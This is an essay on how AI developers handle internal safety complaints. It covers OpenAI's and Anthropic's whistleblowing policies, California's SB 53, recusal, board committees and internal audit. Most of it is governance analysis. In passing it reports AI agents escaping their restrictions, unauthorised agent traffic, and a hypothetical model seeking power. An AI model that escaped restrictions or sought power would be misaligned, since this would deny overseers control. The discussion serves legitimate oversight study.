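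OpenAI classes retaliation as misconduct, so the conflict check applies. It defines retaliation fairly broadly, to include taking away responsibilities and deliberately isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". That is reasonable, since reporting a concern shouldn't protect anyone from criticism of bad work. But a bad appraisal is also the easiest way to punish an employee and deny it, as the dispute between Attaullah Baig and Meta illustrates. Someone therefore has to decide whether the feedback was honest.

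OpenAI may check on an employee 30 to 45 days after an investigation into certain complaints, including those about retaliation and harassment. That check could catch an abrupt demotion, but would probably miss a poor rating in an annual appraisal or a missed promotion.

Under an appendix to the policy, an OpenAI employee can ask for temporary changes to her reporting structure during a sexual harassment inquiry in India. The company doesn't offer this to an evaluator who has accused her manager of deleting test results, though it would be just as useful to her. Someone else could assign her work and write her next appraisal during the investigation.

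Employees also take a risk if they seek advice before reporting a concern. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosures to third parties and the unauthorised use of alternative communication channels. When it published the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. An evaluator who asks an outside friend whether forty runs are enough to worry about could therefore be investigated herself, as were the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. Employees can contact a regulator without telling the company, but it is daunting to do so with a half-formed worry.

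### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with the help of outside specialists, including the convenor of the international standard on internal whistleblowing systems, and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI judged that the 2026 policy significantly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so they may not have caused the improvements.

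AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance, because the 2024 policy had relied heavily on company lawyers, whose duty is to protect the company. It also approved of the separate category for safety concerns and of the new timetable. Its main remaining criticism was that it is unclear how independent Compliance is from lawyers, HR and executives. It also pointed out that employees have no way to appeal, or to go straight to the SSC if they disagree with an outcome, and that OpenAI doesn't make clear whether its promises against retaliation are legally binding. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI may do some of these things without mentioning them in the policy.

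AIWI helps whistleblowers find lawyers and advises people to consult one before they report anything serious. It still called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI developer had published, so its criticisms don't look like reflexive hostility. The count of eight out of 13 recommendations is rather generous, though, because OpenAI only partly met some of the eight. For example, the informal review of safety concerns counts as progress, even though AIWI couldn't tell whether the experts would be independent.

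AIWI's response to Anthropic's December 2025 policy was more preliminary. AIWI praised the company for publishing the policy without being forced to by a scandal or a regulator. It also asked how the policy related to Anthropic's unpublished policies, to what extent it covered outside research partners, and on what legal basis Anthropic considered internal reports protected from retaliation. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered these questions publicly, although it expanded the reporting channels two months later.

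### What other developers publish

Most other developers reveal much less. In December 2025, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published either no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one. In June 2026, AIWI's *AI Companies*, a comparison of six developers, still listed OpenAI as the only one with a public policy. It may not count Anthropic's policy because the policy's scope is narrow, or AIWI may not have updated the page. None of the six publishes figures on how its whistleblowing system works in practice.

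The situation in China is similar. Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report violations to a compliance officer and promises not to retaliate, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). A rule that names one compliance officer doesn't work when the report is about that officer. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, skipped the section on whistleblowing in the institute's survey.

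There is some reason for concern about unpublished whistleblowing policies, though secrecy does not prove that a system is bad. AIWI reports that Google ranked among the bottom three in an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, did not respond when a journalist asked whether they would publish their policies. One AI company that AIWI hasn't named sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to have companies publish these policies.

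AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors at leading developers, and found that many didn't know about their company's reporting system or didn't understand it. One former employee told AIWI that the company automatically informed managers when someone took training on whistleblowing. If that is accurate, an evaluator who wanted to report her manager could alert that manager just by taking the training. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and people who distrust their employer may have been more willing to take part, so the interviews are better evidence that such problems exist than of how common they are.

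### California's SB 53

A company can change its own policy at any time, and employees may not be able to enforce it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turned some of these promises into legal duties from January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that SB 53's whistleblower provisions were the first for AI in any US state.

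SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition fits evaluators well, but it could leave out a product engineer who notices something dangerous. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers and colleagues with the authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Transformer notes that these thresholds are higher than those in SB 1047. One successful hacking test might not meet them, though an evaluator could argue that a misleading safety report breaks the act.

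Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, they don't have to share it with that person.

| What SB 53 requires of a large developer | OpenAI's policy of January 2026 | Anthropic's RSP since February 2026 |
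|---|---|---|
| An anonymous internal channel | Yes | Yes |
| Monthly updates to the person who reported | One update within 30 days, and only for misconduct | Not promised |
| Quarterly reports to officers and directors | Not promised | Quarterly updates to the board, on potential breaches of the RSP |
| An exception for an accused officer or director | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| No retaliation | Yes | Yes |

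The gaps in the table don't prove that either company is breaking the law, because SB 53 requires the process but not a public description of it. Either company may be sending monthly updates without having promised to. But an employee deciding whether to risk making a report can't know that from the published text alone. OpenAI does link to the act and to the attorney general's whistleblower page, and it opens its anonymous channel to all staff, including those the act doesn't cover.

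The exception for the accused is the only part of SB 53 that deals directly with complaints about a company's leaders. AIWI describes it as requiring a separate escalation process when misconduct involves senior leaders, but the exception only affects who receives the quarterly report. It lifts the duty to inform the accused without expressly forbidding the company from informing them. It also doesn't specify who investigates, so a developer could apparently comply while the chief executive's subordinates investigated the chief executive, as long as it informed the other officers and directors within three months.

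Even so, the quarterly report would improve on OpenAI's written policy. If the evaluator's complaint met the act's thresholds, OpenAI would have to show it to the directors, and nobody at the company could decide that it wasn't serious enough for the board. But the other officers would also see it, including some who might want the launch to go ahead, so the complaint would be harder to keep confidential.

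None of these timetables is short enough for a launch that is a week away. OpenAI would have acknowledged a misconduct report by then but wouldn't yet owe the evaluator an update. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, but the next quarterly update could be almost three months off. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's RSP requires the company to delay the release while someone checks whether the forty runs were genuine, so either company could follow its procedure exactly and reach the right answer only after the model is out.

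### The European directive and the federal bill

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to designate an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. Companies must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including breaches of the AI Act, which added specific protections for people who work with AI companies.

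The EU directive's impartiality requirement is a better test than anything in SB 53 for a complaint about the person who would normally handle it, because it applies to whoever follows up on the report. But the directive lets a company choose one of its own employees or departments. In the European appendix to its policy, OpenAI designates Compliance as "the impartial function". Compliance could plausibly be impartial about a complaint against a research manager. If the complaint is about the head of Compliance or an executive who controls its budget, the designation does not ensure impartiality, and OpenAI names no substitute. OpenAI does give European employees stronger written protection of their identity, promising not to reveal it beyond authorised staff without their explicit consent unless the law requires it.

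The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with some support from both parties, but it had not become law by late January 2026. Transformer judged in December 2025 that new federal protections were unlikely to pass soon, partly because the Trump administration was concentrating on stopping states from regulating AI. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic nevertheless openly supported SB 53.

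The missing federal law matters most for people who report only inside their company. In *Digital Realty*, the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only whistleblowers who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so someone who tells only the compliance department doesn't qualify. AIWI adds that existing whistleblower laws may not cover some safety concerns at all, especially outside California. An evaluator in another state who follows her employer's advice and raises a danger internally first may therefore have less legal protection than if she had gone straight to a regulator.

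## Whether recusal can work

When a complaint accuses the manager who would normally handle it, the simplest remedy is for him to withdraw. Judges and company directors routinely do this when they have a conflict of interest. An AI developer could adopt the rule without reorganising anything, and people who understand the model could still judge the complaint. A manager can also withdraw without admitting wrongdoing, so he has less reason to resist.

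A recusal rule has to specify what counts as a conflict, who decides whether one exists, who takes over, what the recused person may still see, and what power he keeps over his substitute and the person who complained. OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules about who receives or investigates some reports, but they say much less about what an accused manager may see or do while a report is being handled.

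### What company directors gain by withdrawing

Delaware law gives directors a selfish reason to withdraw from decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. Under section 144 of the state's General Corporation Law, a director who wants to sell his company a building he owns can protect the sale from most legal challenges by disclosing his interest and leaving the decision to directors who have none. If most of the board has a conflict, a 2025 amendment requires a committee of at least two disinterested directors for the same protection. Without such approval, a court may make the people behind the deal prove that it was fair.

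Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so this law applies to them, but it was designed for cases like the director with the building, who gains at the shareholders' expense. An executive who owns shares and releases a dangerous model too early may gain along with the other shareholders, while the danger falls mostly on outsiders. Under section 365 of the same law, owning shares doesn't by itself give a director of a public benefit corporation a conflict when he balances profit against the public interest. A developer that took its definition of a conflict from company law would therefore miss the conflict that comes from owning shares, which most of its leaders probably have.

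### What counts as a conflict

US federal judges have a much stricter rule about shares. A judge must withdraw from any case in which she knows that she has a financial interest, however small. The Wall Street Journal nevertheless found that 131 judges took part in 685 cases between 2010 and 2018 involving companies in which they or their families owned shares. The judges' explanations included flawed internal procedures and not knowing that a spouse's shares counted, according to ABA Journal's *To recuse or not?*

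Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the judges had broken the rule, but in the Supreme Court's *2021 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary* he put compliance at 99.97%, based on the 2.5 million civil cases that courts had received in that period. This figure overstates compliance, because in most of those cases the judge presumably had no shares in either side, so the rule didn't apply. If judges had a conflict in 7,000 cases, they failed to withdraw from about 10% of them, and if they had one in 1,000 cases, they failed to withdraw from nearly 70%. Nobody in this exchange gave the actual number of conflicts. About a fifth of the district judges who disclosed individual shareholdings heard at least one case involving their own shares, according to The Hill's *131 federal judges failed to recuse themselves from cases*.

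The Hill also reports the Journal's finding that about two thirds of the rulings favoured the judge's financial interest. That figure alone doesn't show bias, because large companies may win as often before judges who own no shares in them. Roberts noted that the Journal had reported no case in which the conflict affected the judge's thinking.

Most of these judges probably made an honest mistake, so a developer shouldn't rely on managers to notice their own conflicts. It could list the conflicts in advance and check each complaint against the list. An obvious entry is responsibility for the launch in question, and another is having approved the report alleged to be misleading. In 1891 Congress barred judges from hearing appeals against their own decisions, but Keller (2025) argues that some judges on the councils that handle misconduct complaints against federal judges still improperly review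 their own decisions.

Specific grounds for recusal also seem easier to enforce than a general ban on bias. Buhai (2011), in *Federal Judicial Disqualification*, examined 1,080 appeals of federal judges' refusals to withdraw between 1980 and 2007. Appeal courts reversed 19.2% of the refusals when the appeal alleged that the law prohibited the judge from hearing the case, but only 7.7% when it alleged general bias against one side.

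### Who decides that there is a conflict

In the federal courts and most states, a judge who is asked to step aside from a case usually decides the request. State supreme court justices decide on their own recusal in 35 states, according to the Brennan Center for Justice (2016). Managers who decide for themselves whether to handle a complaint are in the same position, and psychologists have good evidence that people judge their own bias badly.

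Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they showed eight biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, the students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. A second class of 30 compared themselves with their classmates, and the gap shrank to 5.05 against 5.85. These students didn't claim to be better than their classmates about procrastination or fear of public speaking, which people easily notice in themselves. In a third survey, 76 airport travellers claimed to be less prone than other travellers to biases that are hard to notice, but not to those that are easy to notice. The hard-to-notice biases were also mostly the more embarrassing ones, so pride may explain part of the result.

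Telling people about a bias didn't do much to help them see it in themselves. In another study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student across six traits. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Only 19 of the 79 accepted that an objective measure would give them a lower rating. Some of the other 60 may have been right, but probably not nearly all.

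The last study comes closest to a dispute between a manager and an evaluator. Twenty pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, and the researchers told one student in each pair that he had done well and the other that he had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score considered the test more valid than his partner did. The students in these pairs rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each person's score had influenced his opinion of the test. They gave their partners an average of 4.30 and themselves 3.57. Nearly all of the gap came from the students who had been told they did well. A manager whose launches have gone well may find it similarly easy to attribute a complaint to resentment. When the researchers asked about a "self-protective" tendency instead, they found no significant difference.

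These were small studies, mostly of students with nothing at stake, and none of them measured whether anyone would withdraw from a decision. *Reshaping Recusal Procedures* (Marbes, 2015) applies the findings to judges, who may sincerely believe they are impartial when they refuse to recuse themselves. Asking a manager whether he can be fair is therefore a poor test, even if he answers honestly.

Data on actual judges are harder to interpret. Appeal courts reversed only 8.1% of the refusals to withdraw in Buhai's study, which could mean that judges usually decide well or that appeal courts are reluctant to overrule them. The rate varied from 0% in one federal circuit to 21% in another, which suggests that local habits matter. Buhai had no figures for unappealed refusals or voluntary withdrawals, so her study can't show how often judges with a conflict stay on. IAALS's *Judicial Recusal* cautions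 that failure to withdraw may not be a systemic problem and that many requests for recusal may have no merit.

Two field experiments tested whether pointing out a conflict of interest changes what a judge does. Krasno, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Campaign Donations, Judicial Recusal, and Disclosure*, found Wisconsin cases in which a lawyer had donated to the judge's election campaign, and sent a random selection of the judges a letter asking them to withdraw. Thorley (2023), in *The Failure of Judicial Recusal and Disclosure Rules*, studied Wisconsin and Texas and concluded that prompting by a third party had no effect on judges' decisions. An evaluator's request that her manager step aside would probably have little effect either.

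Someone other than the person challenged could decide whether that person should step aside. Abramson (1994) notes in *Deciding Recusal Motions* that another judge probably won't know the circumstances behind the request. A 1911 law avoids this problem by letting a party to a federal trial swear that the judge is personally biased. If the statement is timely and gives sufficient facts, another judge takes over without anyone deciding whether the facts are true. Each party can do this only once per case. The procedure is rarely used, partly because judges seldom provide the facts a party would need. A developer could let anyone who files a safety complaint reject one proposed handler without giving reasons.

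Managers could also misuse recusal to remove an opponent. *Deciding Not to Decide*, a study of the US Supreme Court, points out that one justice's withdrawal can change who wins a close case. On a small safety committee, a research leader might argue that the member who has criticised a model most is biased against it. A judge who forms a low opinion of one side from the evidence at trial doesn't have to withdraw, and the same rule should apply to a safety official who forms a low opinion of a model from its test results.

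### Why declaring a conflict is not enough

A milder rule would let the manager stay involved after declaring his interest in the launch, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that such disclosure can make things worse. Cain describes the experiment in full in his dissertation of the same name.

The researchers assigned 147 Carnegie Mellon students to be estimators or advisers. Estimators briefly saw six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average, from about three feet away, and earned more the closer their guesses came to the jars' values. Advisers could examine the jars closely and suggested values to the estimators. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. Others earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and estimators were told about this in only half of those groups.

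| Average result | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Amount by which the suggestion exceeded the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

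Advisers exaggerated about twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Cain and colleagues think that some advisers were compensating for the suspicion they expected, and that others felt free to exaggerate because the estimator had been warned. Estimators moved further from the advice after a warning, but the difference was not significant and was too small to make up for the extra exaggeration.

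People in the experiment tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, even though the errors on individual jars were larger. The fall in estimators' earnings also just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, which used the sale prices of real houses and gave participants much more information. This time disclosure did make estimators discount the advice significantly, but its effects on earnings were similar to those in the first experiment.

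Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of those experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, but an evaluator's manager has no competitors.

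A manager should still declare a conflict, since nobody can make him withdraw over one they don't know about. But after he declares it, he should stop advising whoever decides. If he tells his substitute that he has a stake in the launch and then explains why the evaluator's runs were faulty, he is in much the same position as the adviser with a disclosed conflict.

### Who takes over

A recused manager shouldn't choose his own substitute. The US Supreme Court considered an extreme version of this problem in *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). The coal company's president had spent $3 million supporting a candidate for West Virginia's highest court, more than two thirds of the candidate's campaign funds. The candidate won, refused to withdraw from the company's appeal, and joined the majority that overturned a $50 million award against the company. The Supreme Court ruled that he should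 have withdrawn, because someone with a stake in the case had a "significant and disproportionate influence in placing the judge on the case". An executive who picks his own investigator has more influence over the choice than the coal company's president had.

Even a substitute chosen by someone else may face the same pressure. Bam (2015) argues in *Recusal Failure* that recusal can remove an elected judge who is biased towards one of the parties, but that the replacement also has to worry about the next election.

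Sometimes everyone qualified has a conflict. Courts then apply the rule of necessity, under which even a judge who is presumed to be biased may decide a case if no substitute is available. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled on federal judges' pay because every federal judge had a stake in the answer. The Brennan Center for Justice explains that obstacles to replacing judges made more sense when travel and communication were slow. An AI developer can rarely claim necessity, because it can bring in an outsider and can usually delay a launch until a suitable one is available.

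### What the recused manager still sees and controls

The accused manager may know something important, for instance that the computer running the tests was faulty that week, so his substitute should be able to question him as a witness. But the manager shouldn't see the draft findings, attend the meeting that settles the complaint, or learn from the file which evaluator complained. He may still guess, so the evaluator needs other protection besides secrecy.

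Recusal is likely to work less well in a company than it does among judges, because a recused executive may keep power over the other people involved. A federal judge who withdraws from a case has no say over the salary or career of the judge who takes over, but an executive may hand the matter to a deputy whose bonus he sets. He may also still write the evaluator's appraisal and choose her next assignment. A recusal rule therefore needs to remove him from the complaint and also bar him from these decisions until at least one full appraisal has passed.

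### If the complaint is about a line manager

In the earlier example, an evaluator found that somebody had deleted forty runs of a hacking test from her report a week before a launch. Suppose her line manager deleted them, and the company gives the complaint to a manager in another department who has no part in the launch.

Recusal can deal with most of this case. The substitute has no reason to protect the line manager and nothing to fear from him. The original runs took three days, so another evaluator could repeat them before the launch and largely settle whether the originals were faulty.

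Recusal is enough if someone other than the line manager writes the evaluator's next appraisal and the people deciding on the release immediately see the deleted runs, marked as disputed. It is not enough if the line manager deleted the runs to please someone above him.

### If the complaint is about the head of safety

Suppose the head of safety had the runs deleted, and the substitute is a colleague who reports to the same executive. At OpenAI in August 2026, that executive would have been Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety.

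The substitute has no personal mistake to hide, which is an improvement. But if the executive wants the launch to go ahead, she can pressure the substitute just as she can pressure the head of safety, so Bam's argument about elected judges applies.

Recusal is not enough here. The executive would also have to withdraw, and the substitute would need to report on this case to someone outside the executive's reporting line. Reporting to someone more senior doesn't solve the problem, because at OpenAI Mark Chen and Sam Altman also have a stake in the launch. The first people above the substitute who aren't executives are on the board. The substitute would also need technical help from people whose careers the head of safety doesn't control, which might mean hiring an outside expert.

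### If the complaint is about the chief executive

For the last and hardest case, suppose the chief executive had the runs deleted and every senior employee owns shares whose value depends on the launch.

Suppose an executive owns $10 million of shares. An on-time launch would raise their value by 3%, or $300,000. The launch also has a 1% chance of causing an accident that cuts their value by 20%, an expected loss of $20,000. Her expected net gain from the launch is $280,000, however much harm the accident would do to other people. Replacing the chief executive with her removes his personal reason to hide the deletion, but she still gains financially if the launch goes ahead.

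The chief executive would also keep a lot of informal power. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Three days later, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned and the board resigned. By 22 November he was chief executive again and the company had a new board. The employees may have been right that the board handled the matter badly, and recusal from one complaint is much less drastic than dismissal. But a senior employee investigating a popular chief executive would know that most of her colleagues might side with him.

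Recusal within management therefore achieves very little in this case. The decision has to go to people who don't work for the chief executive or gain from the launch, such as outside directors without shares, who would choose their own lawyer and technical expert to advise them. They would need the power to hold the release while they investigate, and any decision about the evaluator's job would need their approval. The chief executive would have to stay away from their meetings and from any board update about the complaint.

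### Sam Altman and the Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has already removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, from one safety role. When it created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included Altman and the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (Fortune, 2024). The committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, so Altman was helping to oversee safety decisions at a company he ran.

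In September, the committee became an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman was no longer a member, according to Fortune (2024). D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, was the fourth member. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) listed the four members but did not mention Altman's departure or give a reason for it.

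This change removed Altman from a standing role, which has several advantages over recusal. Nobody has to notice a conflict before each launch, and Altman doesn't have to judge his own impartiality. The removal also covers launches that nobody complains about, which a rule that depends on complaints would miss. The committee loses his knowledge of the company in its discussions but can still ask him questions.

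Altman left the committee but remained chief executive, and he still decides on releases or chooses who does. He also kept the board seat he had regained earlier in 2024, and the full board shares oversight of launches with the committee. If an employee accused him of hiding a test result, he would still need to withdraw from the board's discussion. OpenAI's leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, so people who work for Altman decide much of what its members hear, although they also have regular contact with the safety and security teams.

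## Boards, internal audit and outside evaluators

A recused manager's replacement usually still works for an executive with a stake in the launch. A board, an internal audit unit and an outside evaluator each give staff a way to raise a finding outside the whole reporting line. How much they help depends on who appoints and pays them, what they can see, whether they can publish it, and whether they can stop a release.

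### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) became independent in September 2024, it gained the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns, Peters reported. The SSC is part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, but according to the OpenAI Foundation, it oversees safety and security throughout OpenAI, including the company that sells the models.

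It is unclear whether every OpenAI release needs the approval of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says the SSC makes the final decision on whether to release a new model. Under the Preparedness Framework, however, the chief executive or a designate decides, and the SSC can review the decision. If approval is required, the chief executive has to convince the committee that a model is safe, but if releases go ahead unless the committee objects, its members have to spot any problem themselves, and quickly.

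The Foundation's board presumably chooses the SSC's members. Sam Altman left the committee in 2024 but kept a board seat, so he may have some say in who joins. The members are still better protected than those of the Safety Advisory Group, whom OpenAI's leadership appoints for a year at a time.

On 9 September 2026, the Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He left in 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards.

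Christiano, an OpenAI director, is unusually worried about AI risk for someone in that role. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make that risk acceptable. He also writes that joining the board is not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

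His expertise should help the SSC question what management tells it. A director who knows how training can teach a model to hide evidence of what it did can ask why a briefing left out the relevant test. But he could not easily tell if somebody had deleted forty runs from a report.

### What the committee did about Astra

The SSC's hardest known case came just before Christiano joined. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September and released it two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company had been considering that rating for several weeks, so the committee may have had much longer than two days to review the case.

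If the TechCrunch account is right, the SSC cleared Astra. OpenAI hasn't said what the members saw, what they asked for or whether any of them disagreed. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly by 11 September on the incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions. OpenAI didn't respond when TechCrunch asked what he thought of its approach to safety since the incidents.

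A committee can influence a release without delaying it, because executives may add safeguards to avoid a refusal. OpenAI strengthened Astra's protections before the launch. But the framework required stronger safeguards at the Critical level, so the company might have added the same ones even with a committee that approved everything.

Outsiders could distinguish the two more easily if developers published how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The number of releases stopped is harder to interpret, since a committee that stops many could be vigilant or making up for poor safety work earlier on.

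The SSC depends mostly on OpenAI's own staff for information, and they can miss a problem even if nobody hides anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Until then, management didn't know what was happening and so couldn't have told the SSC.

### Anthropic's board and its Trust

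Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors. This lets it change who oversees the chief executive, but too slowly to affect a launch that is a week away.

The Trust's more direct power is its say, with the board, over Risk Reports that base their argument partly on the risk other developers' models already pose. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) presumably decide which argument a report uses, and they don't need the approval of the board or the Trust if they argue that the model's risk is low in absolute terms. An overconfident report that makes this argument therefore gets less scrutiny than an honest one that cites the risk from competitors' models.

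Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, would have liked Anthropic to require the board's approval for any model above a certain level of ability. They think this would be a relatively small burden on the company. Without such a requirement, the directors can presumably still overrule the chief executive, but only by intervening on their own initiative.

The policy does provide some information that doesn't come from management. Every year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. This review could catch a missing report or a skipped approval, but a company can follow every step and still misjudge a model.

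Anthropic must have an outsider examine a Risk Report itself only if it has significantly redacted the report and the model is "highly capable". To qualify, a model must be able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that could threaten international security. When Anthropic introduced this rule in February 2026, it argued that broader outside review wasn't feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund responded that Anthropic could help create such organisations by promising to work with them.

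### The case for internal audit

Directors outside management work part-time and depend on executives for information, and Schuett argues that internal auditors can correct for this. While a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment, for instance by explaining that the company's method of testing models is flawed.

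Suppose, for illustration, that a worrying result goes through five managers on its way to the board, and each has a 90% chance of passing it on without softening it. The board then gets a clear account 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If auditors compare the managers' account with the original records and catch half of the softened results, the figure rises to about 80%. If the managers influence the auditors, who then catch only a tenth of the softened results, it rises to only 63%.

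According to Schuett, auditors at an AI developer could examine how staff choose which abilities to test, attend discussions of the results and challenge biased interpretations. They could also check whether the company really follows its safety framework or complies only superficially. In the evaluator's case, auditors could find the forty deleted runs by comparing her report with the logs, much as the researchers in Gujarat caught false pollution readings by repeating the measurements.

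He would also let employees take complaints to the auditors. In his example, a research lead wants to release a model that shows signs of seeking power, and threatens to fire an engineer who objects. The auditors could take the case straight to the board while keeping sensitive information inside the company.

Schuett admits that internal audit would add friction and might delay a release by weeks or months. He thinks it could still be in the developer's interest, since Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is rather weak, because auditors checking for catastrophic risks might not have noticed a factual error in a demonstration, and a sudden fall in the share price doesn't measure the lasting cost.

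More seriously, senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, even when the auditors report to the board. Schuett calls staying independent an ongoing challenge for every internal audit function and recommends adding outside checks. He also thinks few people know enough about both auditing and AI. Auditors who can't follow a technical argument would have to ask the researchers they are auditing to explain it.

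### What the auditors would examine, and how often

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides internal audit work into three levels. Auditors can examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), or the company's decisions, including who approves a release and who can override an objection.

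Model audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of decisions cost less and stay useful for longer, though they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit reporting company that had written policies for handling security incidents but hadn't fixed known weaknesses, which hackers exploited in 2017.

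Auditing decisions looks like the best place to start when assessing independence. An auditor doesn't need to be an expert on hacking to establish that a draft contained forty runs, that they were missing from the final version, and who made the change. The auditor would need technical help to judge whether the runs were valid.

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways of staffing the unit:

| Staffing | Main advantage | Main drawback |
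|---|---|---|
| Employees only | Auditors know the company and can see sensitive material safely | Outsiders may think the company is marking its own work |
| A head of audit inside the company, with outside specialists | Combines inside knowledge with outside expertise | Responsibilities can become unclear |
| An outside firm | Looks most independent and is quick to set up | Sensitive information leaves the company, and the firm knows less about how it works |

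They favour an in-house head of audit who brings in specialists as needed. They also suggest a waiting period before auditors recruited from the company's own technical staff audit controls they helped design.

Auditors would need to see policies and organisation charts, internal reports, incident records, test results and, for some work, logs and code. A company can limit the security risk of this access by letting fewer auditors see the more sensitive material, keeping it in a secure environment or granting access for a fixed time. But if managers control these limits, they can use them to hide embarrassing material from auditors. The board, or a head of audit who answers to it, would therefore need to make the final decision on access.

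According to Gomez and colleagues, major model releases come about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover roughly three releases. They recommend faster, more limited reviews for urgent problems, but even these take six to eight weeks, or about 40% to 50% of the time between releases. Internal auditors could discover after a launch that somebody had removed the forty runs. To find out beforehand, they would need continuous access to test results or a board willing to delay the launch.

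There is no good public evidence that any AI developer has an internal audit unit for AI safety. Relying on public information, Schuett wrote in 2024 that none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit function. Such units are now standard at listed companies, so Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner presumably have internal auditors for their finances. It is unclear whether even Microsoft's auditors examine AI risks. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any internal or outside check covered developers' governance or their compliance with their safety frameworks.

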